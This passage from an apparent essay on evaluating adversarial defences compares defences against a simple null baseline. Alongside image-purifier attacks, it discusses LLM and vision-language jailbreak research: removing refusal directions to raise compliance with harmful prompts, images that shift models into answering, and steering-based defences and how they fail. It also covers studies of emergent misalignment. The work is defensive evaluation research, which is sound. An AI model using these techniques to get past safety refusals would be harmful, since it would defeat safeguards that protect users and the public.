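The source of the direction clearly matters most. Bosco and Srinivasan also call where the push happens "irrelevant", because the 95% intervals overlap. That seems too strong for Mistral. With rates of 15.0% and 23.0% on 100 prompts each, a rough calculation shows that the difference could be as large as about 19 points. An equivalence test like the one for the DC mask would have supported the claim better.

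The 100.0% overstates how often the model gave harmful help, because steering with a direction from the running total can break the output into repetitive text, which the automated judge still counts as compliance. When Bosco and Srinivasan tested an existing defence of this kind, only 9.5% of its answers to harmful prompts were coherent. The control shows that the direction fails as a defence, but it provides little evidence of how dangerous the resulting text is.

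### Random directions

Any large change to a model's activations might affect its refusals. To test this, Bosco and Srinivasan removed the refusal direction from the activations on harmful prompts, measured how often the model then answered, and compared this with removing a random direction. They had found each refusal direction in a different model and rotated it to fit the model they were testing.

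| Model | Nothing removed | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

For Falcon-Mamba, removing a random direction has no visible effect, so the result supports the claim about as well as such a test can. The result for RWKV-6 is less clear, because removing the refusal direction raises the answer rate by 51.7 points, but removing a random one raises it by 29.3, more than half as much. The refusal direction still has the larger effect, by 22.4 points, but without the control, someone could easily have credited it with the whole rise.

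In a separate test, Bosco and Srinivasan used a more flexible method to transfer directions both ways within three pairs of models. Removing the transferred refusal direction raised the answer rate by 25.5 to 76.5 points, while removing a random direction never raised it by more than 5.5 points.

Random pushes can also make a model less safe. On RWKV-6, steering with the refusal direction lowered attack success from 47.5% to 17.5%, but a random push of matching size raised it to 82.5%. Clearly, not every disturbance helps here, though that idea is often plausible for attacked images.

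### Removing the shift that an image causes

Random directions matter for a related defence for vision-language models. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that adding a picture to a harmful request makes some models more likely to answer it. They average a model's activations separately for requests it answered and requests it refused, and call the difference between the two averages the jailbreak direction.

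The JRS-Rem defence runs each request with and without the picture. It measures how far the picture moved the activations along the jailbreak direction and, if the movement is large enough, subtracts it. In effect, this resets the coordinate along that direction to the value it would have had without the picture. The defence uses the same direction for every request but calculates the amount to subtract separately for each one.

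To test whether the direction causes jailbreaks, Wei and colleagues also pushed refused requests along it, and between 67.7% and 80.1% of them became successful jailbreaks. The more of the jailbreak component they removed, the lower attack success fell. This is decent evidence that the direction matters, but the RWKV-6 result shows why the 67.7–80.1% should be compared with the success rate for random pushes of equal length. If random pushes turned half of the refusals into jailbreaks, much less of the effect could be attributed to the jailbreak direction.

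A useful control on the attack side added a blank image to harmful requests, which raised the jailbreak rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28%. A blank image contains no harmful content, so some of the danger comes from merely having an image in the input.

Among the defences they compare is CMRM, which pulls the activations for a request with a picture back toward those for text alone. It is a cruder pull than JRS-Rem and isn't restricted to the jailbreak direction. On requests paired with both a generated picture and an image of harmful keywords, the attack success rates on one benchmark were:

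| Model | No defence | CMRM | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.4% | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 73.1% | 12.3% | 5.1% |

For LLaVA, JRS-Rem's narrower correction is far better than CMRM's cruder pull. CMRM also reduced LLaVA's score on a general benchmark from 1,754.9 to 679.8, while JRS-Rem left it unchanged. For ShareGPT4V, though, CMRM provides most of the reduction in attack success.

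JRS-Rem would also be easy to compare with a detect-then-refuse rule. It already processes each request without its picture, so the system could refuse whenever the model refuses the text alone. That rule might work well when the text is openly harmful, but it should work badly when the harmful part is only in the picture. JRS-Rem lowers attack success in that case too, on one dataset from 67.0% to 35.3% for LLaVA. Testing both methods on both kinds of request would show where the more complicated correction is worth having.

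### Blending toward a safe centroid

The defence in *NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes three safe variants of each prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a risk analysis, and compares the model's activations for the prompt with those for the variants. If they differ too much, one branch moves the activations toward a safe direction or a safe centroid (the average of a group of safe activations) so that the model refuses. Another branch tries to give a helpful answer to harmless prompts that look suspicious.

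They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 2,416 jailbreak prompts and 2,925 harmless prompts, and counted an attack as successful whenever the system didn't block the response.

| System | Attack success | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.56% | 30.26% |
| Direct steering | 23.92% | 33.54% |
| Another runtime intervention | 24.92% | 33.40% |
| Llama-Guard-3, a text classifier | 26.61% | 9.61% |
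| NeuroArmor | 1.57% | 22.05% |

Direct steering is the most relevant control here because it tests how well a push along a safety direction works without the safe variants. It stops 426 of the 1,004 successful attacks, but 418 of those come from two of the nine attack families, which disguise requests by encoding or translating them. It makes almost no difference in the other seven families, while NeuroArmor reduces successful attacks in all nine.

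NeuroArmor as a whole clearly does better than direct steering, but this doesn't establish how much the centroid contributes. The system also has a detector, rules for choosing between branches, and a way of rewriting long conversations, and any of these might account for most of the 22-point lead. Lin and colleagues claim only that using safe variants to choose between refusing and helping works better than steering every prompt.

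Three controls would separate these explanations. The first keeps the detector and returns a stock refusal, as Bosco and Srinivasan did. The second uses the safe variants of a different prompt. The third uses one centroid for all prompts, which is the shared-point baseline applied only to flagged prompts. If a single centroid worked as well, the pull wouldn't require prompt-specific variants, although the detector still might.

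The text classifier is probably stronger than its row suggests. It blocks only 9.61% of harmless prompts, while the undefended model refuses 30.26%, so the row appears to measure the classifier alone. In practice it would run alongside the model, and an attack would have to get past both. Together they would let through no more attacks than the classifier alone, and perhaps far fewer, but they would block at least 30.26% of harmless prompts.

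### Results by claim

| Control | Result | Claim affected |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter beside BaP, in *Backdoor as Probe* | The filter wins on 5 of 16 datasets with the larger CLIP and on none with the default | BaP's advantage over a blur doesn't carry over fully to other CLIP models |
| BaP without its escape step | Robust accuracy falls from 52.3% to 22.3% | Moving toward clean features explains little of the gain |
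| Cheap transformations at matched clean cost, in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* | 85.0% for the purifier, at most 40.0% for the controls | The purifier does more than disturb the input: supported |
| The same purifier without its mask | A difference of less than 5 points | The mask helps by finding where to purify: not supported |
| Fixed noise level at SSNI's clean accuracy | The fixed level is 18.3 points more robust | Estimating the noise level from the input helps: contradicted |
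| Same push for every prompt, by Bosco and Srinivasan | Equal attack success, but 86.0% of harmless prompts refused against 12.0% | The detector prevents needless refusals and adds no protection |
| Stock refusal after the same detector | No worse than steering | Steering protects better than detection alone: not supported |
| Random direction removed | No effect on Falcon-Mamba, more than half of the effect on RWKV-6 | The refusal direction is special: well supported for the first model, partly for the second |
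| Cruder pull toward text-only activations, by Wei and colleagues | Much weaker than JRS-Rem on LLaVA, fairly close on ShareGPT4V | Isolating the jailbreak direction is worth the effort: depends on the model |
| Direct steering, by Lin and colleagues | 23.92% attack success against 1.57% | The full system beats a simple push: supported, with the centroid's share unknown |

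## What does beating, or losing to, the baseline prove?

Beating the baseline is evidence about why a defence works, but evidence that it protects the classifier comes from surviving an adaptive attack. Papers often conflate these claims about mechanism and security, though either can be true without the other. For example, a paper might argue that its purifier returns attacked images to where clean images lie, and conclude that the classifier is safe from an attacker who has read the paper.

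### Four possible results

A defence "survives" here if its robust accuracy stays clearly above the undefended model's under the strongest attack anyone has tried. Survival is a matter of degree, and a better attack can always overturn the finding.

| | The defence survives adaptive attacks | An adaptive attack breaks the defence |
|---|---|---|
| It beats the baseline | Some of the protection needs something the baseline lacks, possibly the stated mechanism | The defence did something extra, or the first attack was faulty, but an informed attacker gets past it |
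| It doesn't beat the baseline | The protection is real, but the structure that the baseline lacks isn't needed for it | Neither claim has support |

The DC purifier for screen-reading agents may well pass both tests, because it stayed well ahead of transformations that take little compute when the attacker targeted each defence directly. Its mask made no detectable difference, though, so passing both tests doesn't confirm every part of an explanation. CLIPure-Cos would also have beaten the baseline, but only because of the faulty attack.

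A model can withstand attacks even when the defence being tested adds little. With Mixup Inference on an adversarially trained network, blending added only 1.4 points under an adaptive attack, so nearly all of the protection came from the network's earlier training. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence that neither made its model robust nor added protection. It compresses images to resist attackers who change only a few pixels, but fooling it took a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

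The comparison with the baseline should use adaptive attacks too, with one optimised against the defence and another against the baseline. Suppose both have 40% accuracy under an oblivious attack, but adaptive attacks reduce the defence to 35% and the baseline to 2%. Testing only with the oblivious attack would miss the defence's 33-point advantage against an informed attacker.

### The defences of 2018 and 2020

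*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven of them worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker. New attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially.

The input transformations by Guo and colleagues were among the six. The strongest of them had kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet, and the new attack reduced this to 0% at the smallest budget they had considered. The attack also produced the wrong label that the attacker wanted every time.

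The attack needed two techniques, and image quilting required both. The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), is for transformations that have no useful gradient. For example, rounding colours to 3 bits gives the same output for most tiny changes in the input, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the transformation normally to get the classifier's output, but computes the gradient as if the transformation had left the image unchanged. This works because the transformed image looks much like the original. Some transformations are also random, so the second technique, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many random draws.

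Two other defences in the study used a model of clean images, as current purifiers do. One of them, PixelDefend, searched for the most probable image near the input. Its claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46%, but its accuracy in the study was 9%.

Defense-GAN replaced a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative network could produce. The attack on it found images that the network could produce and that the classifier still got wrong. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave such an image alone, so the mechanism could work exactly as described and still give no protection. (The real version was imperfect, which oddly helped it, and the attack succeeded only 45% of the time.)

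By 2020, most papers on new defences included their own adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* covers thirteen defences from leading conferences, and its attacks got past all of them. Most of the defences added no robustness to the models they were protecting.

The original attacks often failed for simple reasons. One defence trained several networks to disagree with each other and reported 48% accuracy under attack. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, running it for 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating it a few times and adding a second attack reduced it to 0%. Pang and colleagues tested Mixup Inference with an adaptive attack that averaged several perturbations, each made by an attack that ignored the blending. This left accuracy at about 57%. Averaging the gradient over many blends at every step reduced it to 43.9%.

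If the evaluator had used the same weak attacks, a null baseline wouldn't have revealed any of this, and many of these defences would probably have beaten it by a wide margin.

### Correct gradients through a purifier

Differentiating through every step of a diffusion purifier normally requires storing all the intermediate results. This takes more memory than most graphics cards have, so earlier evaluators often used approximate gradients. The usual solution is to save only the image at each step and recompute the rest when calculating the gradient.

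Two recent studies did this carefully. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the earlier code that attempted it, including rounding that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, extended the approach to energy-based purifiers, which nudge the image through many small, noisy steps toward images that a network rates as more probable. Both studies compared full gradients with BPDA on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

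| Study | Purifier | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure | 72.3% | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | GDMP, a guided version | 53.5% | 16.8% |
| Du and colleagues | DiffPure | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Du and colleagues | A diffusion model with discrete steps | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Du and colleagues | Energy-based model | 49.8% | 6.1% |

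Each figure combines the classifier's answers on many purified copies of an image, 10 for Kassis and colleagues and 50 for Du and colleagues.

BPDA approximates a purifier this complicated only crudely, so it is fairer to compare new attacks with the best earlier ones. Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy from a published 62.1% to 48.1% when the classifier saw one purified copy. Compared with DiffAttack, an earlier method, Du and colleagues' attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 61.6% to 42.8% and the discrete model's from 67.7% to 35.3%.

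The 61.6% for DiffPure comes from Du and colleagues, who rescored DiffAttack's images with 50 purified copies. DiffAttack's own paper reports 46.9%. Du and colleagues argue that the original scoring counted an attack as successful after one unlucky purification. That seems reasonable, but it means that much of the 19-point gap depends on the scoring.

The two studies used different code and different test images, but both found that DiffPure scores about 40% when many copies vote. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores about 0% at this budget, so a substantial part of DiffPure's reported robustness was real, although much of it was an artefact of weak attacks.

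The source of the remaining 40% is less clear. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker with full gradients can make the diffusion model itself produce images that the classifier misclassifies. They attribute the remaining robustness to the randomness of purification, not to a reliable return to clean images. If so, the usual explanation of DiffPure would be mostly wrong, even though the defence would beat the shared-point baseline and partly survive adaptive attack. A suitable control would add the same noise and remove it with a simple denoiser that has no model of natural photographs.

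The remainder also depends on the rules of the attack. DiffPure scores 17.2% if the attacker wins whenever any of ten purified copies fools the classifier. That rule suits an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth changes across the whole picture, limited by a measure of visible similarity instead of a fixed limit per pixel. No purified classifier they tested kept more than 3.1%, even with voting. This attack isn't comparable with one limited to 8/255 per pixel, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

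The original test of MimicDiffusion, another purifier, had a more basic problem because the attack got no useful signal. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. That guidance is a gradient, so the attack ran into the same software default as the one on CLIPure. Reported robust accuracy was 92.7%. With the missing gradients restored, it fell to 25.8% with voting and 2.7% under the any-copy rule.

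### A front end that does almost nothing

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) came across a component that beats standard attacks. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only that network, for at most one pass through the data and with a tiny learning rate. The network's skip connection adds the input directly to the output, which keeps the result close to the original image.

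These are their results for ResNet-18, a standard classifier, on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

| Attack | Without the front end | With the front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD | 0% | 88% |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | Not run | 75% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 1% | 1% |
| PGD with gradients that bypass the front end | Not run | 0% |

This front end would almost certainly beat the shared-point baseline by more than 80 points under PGD, and it doesn't lower accuracy on clean inputs. It leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before, but someone who saw only the first three rows would have good reason to think that it removes the perturbation.

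Surprisingly, such a component can disrupt the attack even though it contains no rounding or other step that obviously destroys gradients. A function can stay very close to its input and still have a misleading slope. For example, g(x) = x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, yet its slope swings between −9 and 11. A trained network could have a similar fine ripple, although Boytsov and colleagues don't establish that this is the cause. The bypass works because it ignores the front end's slope and uses the classifier's gradient directly.

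In another experiment, they combined three such models, whose underlying classifiers had some adversarial training, and picked one at random for each query. This ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 18.2% when the attacker computed adversarial images for the classifiers without their front ends. The second attack is in effect oblivious, yet it did far better than the attacks with access to the whole model. So an evaluator shouldn't assume that the adaptive attack is always stronger. It's safer to run both and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly each time.

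### Checking that the attack can find something

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) tell these apart by planting adversarial examples and checking whether the attack finds them.

For each clean image, the evaluator samples some altered versions well inside the attack budget and others at its edge. The evaluator runs them all through the defended network up to its last layer, then replaces that layer with a new one that gives the inner images one label and the edge images another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge image is an adversarial example for the clean one. The evaluator then runs the paper's original attack on the modified network. The attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the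 images.

Of thirteen published evaluations that had overestimated robustness, eleven failed the test. In one case, the attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After the bug was fixed and the number of steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

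This test is a control on the attack. It replaces the target with something the attack ought to break, whereas the null baseline is a control on the defence and replaces it with something that lacks the claimed structure. A defence's gain over the null baseline means little unless the attack is competent against both. This test would probably have exposed the faulty attack on CLIPure-Cos, because the attack would have had to find the planted examples using the same broken gradients.

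Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. Two of the thirteen flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes and inflated its measured accuracy. The test couldn't reveal this problem because the modified network makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, the test was too easy, since random guessing found the planted examples more than 75% of the time.

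Failing shows only that the evaluator can't trust the robustness figure, not that the defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues also found four later attacks that broke their targets but scored below 95%, which suggests that stronger attacks exist.

### Attacking the shared-point baseline

An adaptive attacker has very little to work around in the shared-point baseline. The attacker knows λ and c, and the transformation T has the same slope, 1 − λ, everywhere. If ℓ(u) is the classifier's loss at u, the chain rule gives

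∇_z ℓ(T(z)) = (1 − λ) · ∇ℓ(u), evaluated at u = T(z)

The standard attack normalises the gradient, so the factor 1 − λ cancels for any λ below 1. The attacker computes the gradient at the pulled input instead of the original one. The baseline has no randomness to average over and no long chain of steps to store. For CLIP, the attacker also differentiates through the rescaling to length one, which standard software handles automatically.

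If the baseline moves pixels toward one point, it would need λ = 0.75 to shrink an attack of 8/255 to 2/255, and undefended CLIP already scored zero at 2/255. That λ also removes three quarters of the picture's contrast, and faded pictures are unlikely to be harder to attack.

If the pull acts on features just before a linear last layer, the attacker faces the same classifier with different biases and still has the whole budget. Robust accuracy may rise slightly, as in the bell-curve example, but a large rise is suspicious unless the classifier now gives nearly every input the same label.

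The baseline is also a useful check on the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that computing gradients through a smooth transformation is often enough to defeat it. The front end by Boytsov and colleagues is an exception, but the shared-point baseline can't conceal small fluctuations in its slope. If an undefended network scores 0% and a mild pull toward the shared point appears to raise this to 40% under an adaptive attack, the evaluator should look for a bug before accepting the result.

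### Objections to the baseline

Beating the baseline rules out a common shift as the explanation for a defence's gain, and the comparison takes very little work. For defences that edit pixels, though, an adaptive attack often reduces the baseline's accuracy to nearly zero. The gain over the baseline is then almost the same as the gain over no defence, and the comparison seems pointless. A defence that wins easily should also be tested against a harder control, such as JPEG compression or the correction computed for another image.

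The reason a defence works determines what people build next, even if someone who just wants to install it can reasonably care only whether it works. In the language-model example, a stock refusal protected as well as steering did, so improving the detector would help more than searching for a better refusal direction. And if a trivial transformation works as well, users can get that protection with fewer resources.

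A defence that ties with the baseline may still provide a real benefit that has been wrongly described. ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a better attack reduced its accuracy from 35% to 15%. Without deletion or reconstruction, the classifier kept at least 10% accuracy, which is more than an ordinary network manages at this budget. Training on damaged and reconstructed pictures had apparently made it somewhat robust. Replacing the reconstruction with a null transformation at test time would therefore lower accuracy by at most a few points, but that would not show the training was useless.

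Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, reach a similar conclusion about a defence in which many networks vote, each trained on pictures altered in a different way. With reversible changes such as flips and rotations, adversarial images made for one network cut the group's accuracy to 32.6% on average. With irreversible ones such as blurring and compression, accuracy stayed around 50%, and adding more networks hardly helped. They conclude that the irreversible changes, not the voting, provided most of the robustness. However, they attacked the irreversible group only with images made for individual networks, because they couldn't easily carry the perturbation back through the change. BPDA is designed for that problem, so part of the 50% accuracy may be due to a weaker attack.

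The control can also share the part of the defence that makes it work. Suppose a purifier is said to work by removing fine detail, and JPEG compression does equally well. JPEG also removes fine detail, so the tie supports that explanation, but it undermines any claim that the purifier needs a model of clean images. Similarly, if a linear pull toward MeanSparse's feature means matched MeanSparse, the threshold would look unnecessary, but the means might still matter. Pulling toward random values instead would test that. The comparison only tests the parts of the defence that the control leaves out, so the evaluator has to name those parts before running it.

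Finally, the test may be too small to show a difference. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images per dataset, and they dismissed a gap of 1.17 percentage points between two attacks because it amounted to three images. Comparisons with a null baseline have the same problem. If a defence gets 115 of 256 attacked images right and the baseline gets 102, the gap is 5.1 points. If each were tested on a separate set of 256 images, the 95% interval for that gap would run from about −3.5 to 13.7 points, so the result would be consistent with either no advantage or a large one.

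Testing the defence and the baseline on the same images can narrow the interval for the gap between them, depending on how often only one of them is right. If only the defence is right on 23 images and only the baseline on 10, the interval is roughly 0.7 to 9.4 points. If those counts are 53 and 40, the gap is still 5.1 points, but the interval widens to about −2.3 to 12.4.

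## How should the baseline be run and reported?

An evaluator should put the baseline in the same place as the defence, tune it with the same care, and test both systems on the same unseen inputs. The evaluator has to make most of the decisions before that final test, because someone who has seen the results can easily pick the anchor or pull strength that gives the answer they hoped for without noticing.

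### Write down the claim first

The evaluator first writes one sentence naming the structure that supposedly produces the gain, because this claim determines which control to use. If the claim is "the defence works because it estimates each image's clean embedding", the shared-point baseline can test it, since the baseline makes no estimate for individual images. It can't test "the defence works because it moves embeddings toward the training mean", because a baseline whose shared point is the training mean does the same thing.

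The evaluator should also decide in advance what would count as failure. Nadaf (2026) did this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which studies how training a language model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Nadaf removed a few directions, called the persona subspace, from the model's activations throughout such training, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. But Nadaf had also required the narrow behaviour the model was trained on to change by no more than 5 percentage points, and that behaviour, giving reckless financial advice, fell from 90.2% to zero. Few people would want to keep that behaviour, but the intervention may remove more than misalignment. Someone who chose the criteria afterwards could easily have left out the requirement to preserve the narrow behaviour.

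### Keep the rest of the pipeline the same

The baseline should replace the defence's edit with a pull toward one point and leave every other step unchanged. If the defence edits CLIP embeddings, the baseline should pull those embeddings and rescale them to length one, as the defence does. If the defence edits pixels after resizing, the baseline should pull the resized pixels. If a defence averages its predictions over ten noisy copies of each image while the baseline classifies the image once, the defence could score higher entirely because of the averaging.

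Some defences include a gate that leaves an input alone unless it looks attacked. The evaluator can run the baseline once on every input and once on only the inputs that the gate flags. The second run gives the baseline the same detector as the defence, so any remaining difference in results comes from how each corrects the flagged inputs.

### Try several anchors, and keep test data out of them

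The evaluator can try several anchors, because a single arbitrary one may make the baseline weak, and beating a weak baseline proves little. For pixels, the anchors can be mid-grey, black and the average training image. For CLIP embeddings, they can include the mean training embedding, the embeddings of a blank sentence and an unrelated sentence, and a few random vectors.

The classifier may score every class about equally on the blank sentence, for example, so an evaluator who tried no other anchor might get a baseline that has almost no effect.

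The anchors should come from training data or from no data. The mean of the attacked test embeddings would include the average shift that the attack caused, and even the mean of the clean test embeddings would depend on the mix of classes in the test set. A defender wouldn't know either in advance.

### Tune both systems equally

The evaluator then tries a range of pull strengths on development data separate from the final test data. If the defence's developers tried 40 settings, the evaluator should try 40 for the baseline too, for example four anchors at ten pull strengths each.

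Unequal tuning favours the system that gets more attempts. With 200 development images and robust accuracy near 40%, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If 40 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best one would look about 7.5 points better than it is. Errors on the same images are correlated, so the actual inflation would be smaller. Testing the chosen setting on new images removes this inflation, but a poorly tuned baseline will still score lower than it could.

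The whole sweep is worth publishing because the result at a single strength can mislead. Nadaf also added the persona direction to an untouched model at ten strengths, and did the same with a random vector. At a strength of 0.3, 45.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 5.4% at 0.5. This drop does not show a recovery, because the count includes only coherent answers, and only 4.7% of answers at 0.5 were coherent. Nadaf had limited the main analysis to strengths up to 0.3 before running it.

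### Match the clean cost, and separately the displacement

The pull may be too weak to have any effect or strong enough to ruin clean accuracy, so the evaluator needs a rule for choosing its strength. The evaluator considers only settings that lose no more clean accuracy than the defence does on the development data, and picks the most robust of them. Users can then see whether something simpler would give them the same robustness without losing more clean accuracy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* also matched its simple transformations on loss of clean accuracy.

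The rule doesn't always narrow the choice of pull strength. If the classes have nearly equal scores at the anchor, every pull strength below 1 may keep enough clean accuracy to qualify. If the defence raises clean accuracy, none may qualify, in which case the evaluator should report the full curve of clean against robust accuracy.

Matching the displacement means moving inputs as far, on average, as the defence does. The pull strength is then

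λ = (average distance the defence moves an input) / (average distance from an input to c)

If the defence moves embeddings by an average of 0.3 and their average starting distance from the anchor is 1.2, λ is 0.25. Both averages should come from attacked development inputs, because a gated defence may hardly move clean ones. For CLIP, rescaling to length one changes the distances, so the evaluator has to search for the right λ. This comparison tests whether it matters where the defence moves an input, or only how far.

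The baseline should use one λ for all inputs. Matching each input separately would mean a stronger pull wherever the defence makes a larger change. The size of that change may depend on whether the input looks attacked, and if it does, the baseline would be using part of the defence's detector.

The two rules can lead to quite different pull strengths, and the evaluator should report both.

### Attack both systems, then test them once

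For the oblivious attack, the evaluator computes the attacked inputs once, against the undefended model, and saves them without compression. Every system then classifies the same files. To prevent label leakage, the evaluator attacks only the inputs that the undefended model classified correctly. The other inputs are not attacked but still count in the total.

The defence and the baseline each need their own adaptive attack, with the same number of steps and restarts. If the evaluator optimises an attack against the defence and reuses the resulting images on the baseline, the attack on the baseline is oblivious rather than adaptive.

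Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't increase the attack's success. For CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, they expect an attack with full access to the model to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. The evaluator should check the baseline and the defence separately, because an attack can converge quickly against the baseline, whose gradients are simple, while still making progress against the defence. Part of the defence's lead would then come from stopping the attack too early.

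They also recommend scoring each input by the worst result across all attacks. If a model classifies 40% of inputs correctly under each of two attacks, but only 25% correctly under both, its robust accuracy is 25%.

The final test uses inputs that were not used to design or tune either system, preferably from new classes or a new dataset. The evaluator fixes the settings beforehand and runs the test once.

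### A worked example

These numbers are invented. Suppose the final test has 1,000 images, and the evaluator has matched the baseline to the defence on clean cost.

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, oblivious attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66% | 2% |
| Defence | 63% | 41% |
| Shared-point baseline | 63% | 35% |

The defence gains 39 points over no defence. The baseline reproduces 33 of them, which leaves a gain over null of 6 points.

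To find out how precise the 6 points are, the evaluator counts the attacked images on which the two systems agree and disagree:

| | Baseline correct | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defence correct | 260 | 150 |
| Defence wrong | 90 | 500 |

The 760 images on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the gap. It comes from the 150 images that only the defence gets right and the 90 that only the baseline gets right:

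gap = (150 − 90) / 1,000 = 0.060

standard error = √(150 + 90 − (150 − 90)²/1,000) / 1,000 = √236.4 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0154

95% interval = 0.060 ± 1.96 × 0.0154, or about 3.0 to 9.0 points

Under this attack, the defence very probably does something that a common pull doesn't, though it may be worth only 3 points.

The interval accounts only for chance in which images were tested, not for the attack's random starting points or the choice of anchor. It also assumes that the images are independent. If they are 200 photographs attacked in five ways each, the evaluator should treat the photograph as the unit, for example by resampling whole photographs and recalculating the gap many times. Nadaf likewise treats each prompt as one unit because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

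A real experiment by Nadaf has similar proportions. Training on bad advice from four subject areas raised the average log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 128.2. Training on the same amount of harmless text, also spread over four areas, raised it by 115.2. The badness of the advice therefore accounts for only about 13 of the 128.2, an effect that someone could have overestimated tenfold without the harmless text as a control.

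### When the interval includes zero

Suppose a smaller test has 200 images, with 25 that only the defence gets right and 20 that only the baseline gets right. The defence leads by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.1 to 9.1. This result is consistent with no difference, but also with a 9-point lead for the defence, so it isn't evidence that the two systems are equal.

To claim that two systems are about equal, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, like the one for the DC purifier's mask. The test's margin is the largest gap that would be too small to matter, say 5 points. The systems count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. In the small test, the interval runs from −3.0 to 8.0, so the result is inconclusive.

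With ten times as many images and the same proportions, the 90% interval would run from 0.8 to 4.2. The defence would then be measurably better than the baseline, but still equivalent to it by the 5-point standard because the difference would be too small to matter.

Researchers have to set the margin before the test, since afterwards they could choose one wide enough to contain the result. The margin should also be small relative to the defence's gain over no defence. If that gain is only 8 points, a 5-point margin could lead them to dismiss a structure responsible for more than half of it.

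A smaller equivalence margin requires a larger test set. If two systems truly perform equally well but disagree on 24% of images, as in the worked example, the evaluator needs about 820 images for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 percentage points, and about 2,300 for the same chance within 3 points.

This distinction mattered in one of Nadaf's experiments, which tested whether editing the trained model's weights could reduce broad misalignment more than it reduced the ability to portray a bad character. The measured difference was −0.23, and its interval included zero. When Nadaf recalculated the interval with the prompt as the unit, it extended outside the equivalence range chosen in advance. Nadaf therefore calls the result "a failure to reject with no equivalence bound attached", and not evidence that the two effects are equal.

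### Random controls

A random direction can help or harm by luck, so one draw is weak evidence about random directions in general. If the defence's direction were no better than random, it would still beat a single random direction half of the time, but it would beat all of 19 random directions only one time in 20.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, lists reliance on single random draws among the field's untested assumptions and suggests using at least 50. That advice is about defences that use randomness, but it also suits random controls. A defence no better than the controls would beat all 50 about 2% of the time.

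Nadaf's control removed only one random subspace, with as many dimensions as the persona subspace. This hardly changed the share of misaligned answers (27.5% compared with 27.7%). Nadaf repeated the training three times with the same random subspace, so the repetitions measure how much the result varies between training runs but not between random subspaces.

Nadaf also points out that removing subspaces of equal dimension can have unequal effects. In the 5,120-dimensional activation space, a random four-dimensional subspace contains on average only 0.08% of an activation's squared length. The persona subspace contains a much larger share. Along at least one of its directions, the typical component was 5% or more of a typical activation's length, compared with about 0.9% for a random direction. Removing the persona subspace was therefore a bigger change, and the model may have responded to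 the size of that change rather than to these particular directions. Nadaf says that a control matched on how much the model uses a subspace is still missing.

The two interventions also differed in how much they damaged the narrow behaviour. Removing the random subspace hardly changed it (89.4% compared with 90.2%), while removing the persona subspace eliminated it. Both measures come from the same alignment scores, so they aren't independent, but a reader might reasonably ask how a more destructive random intervention would have affected misalignment.

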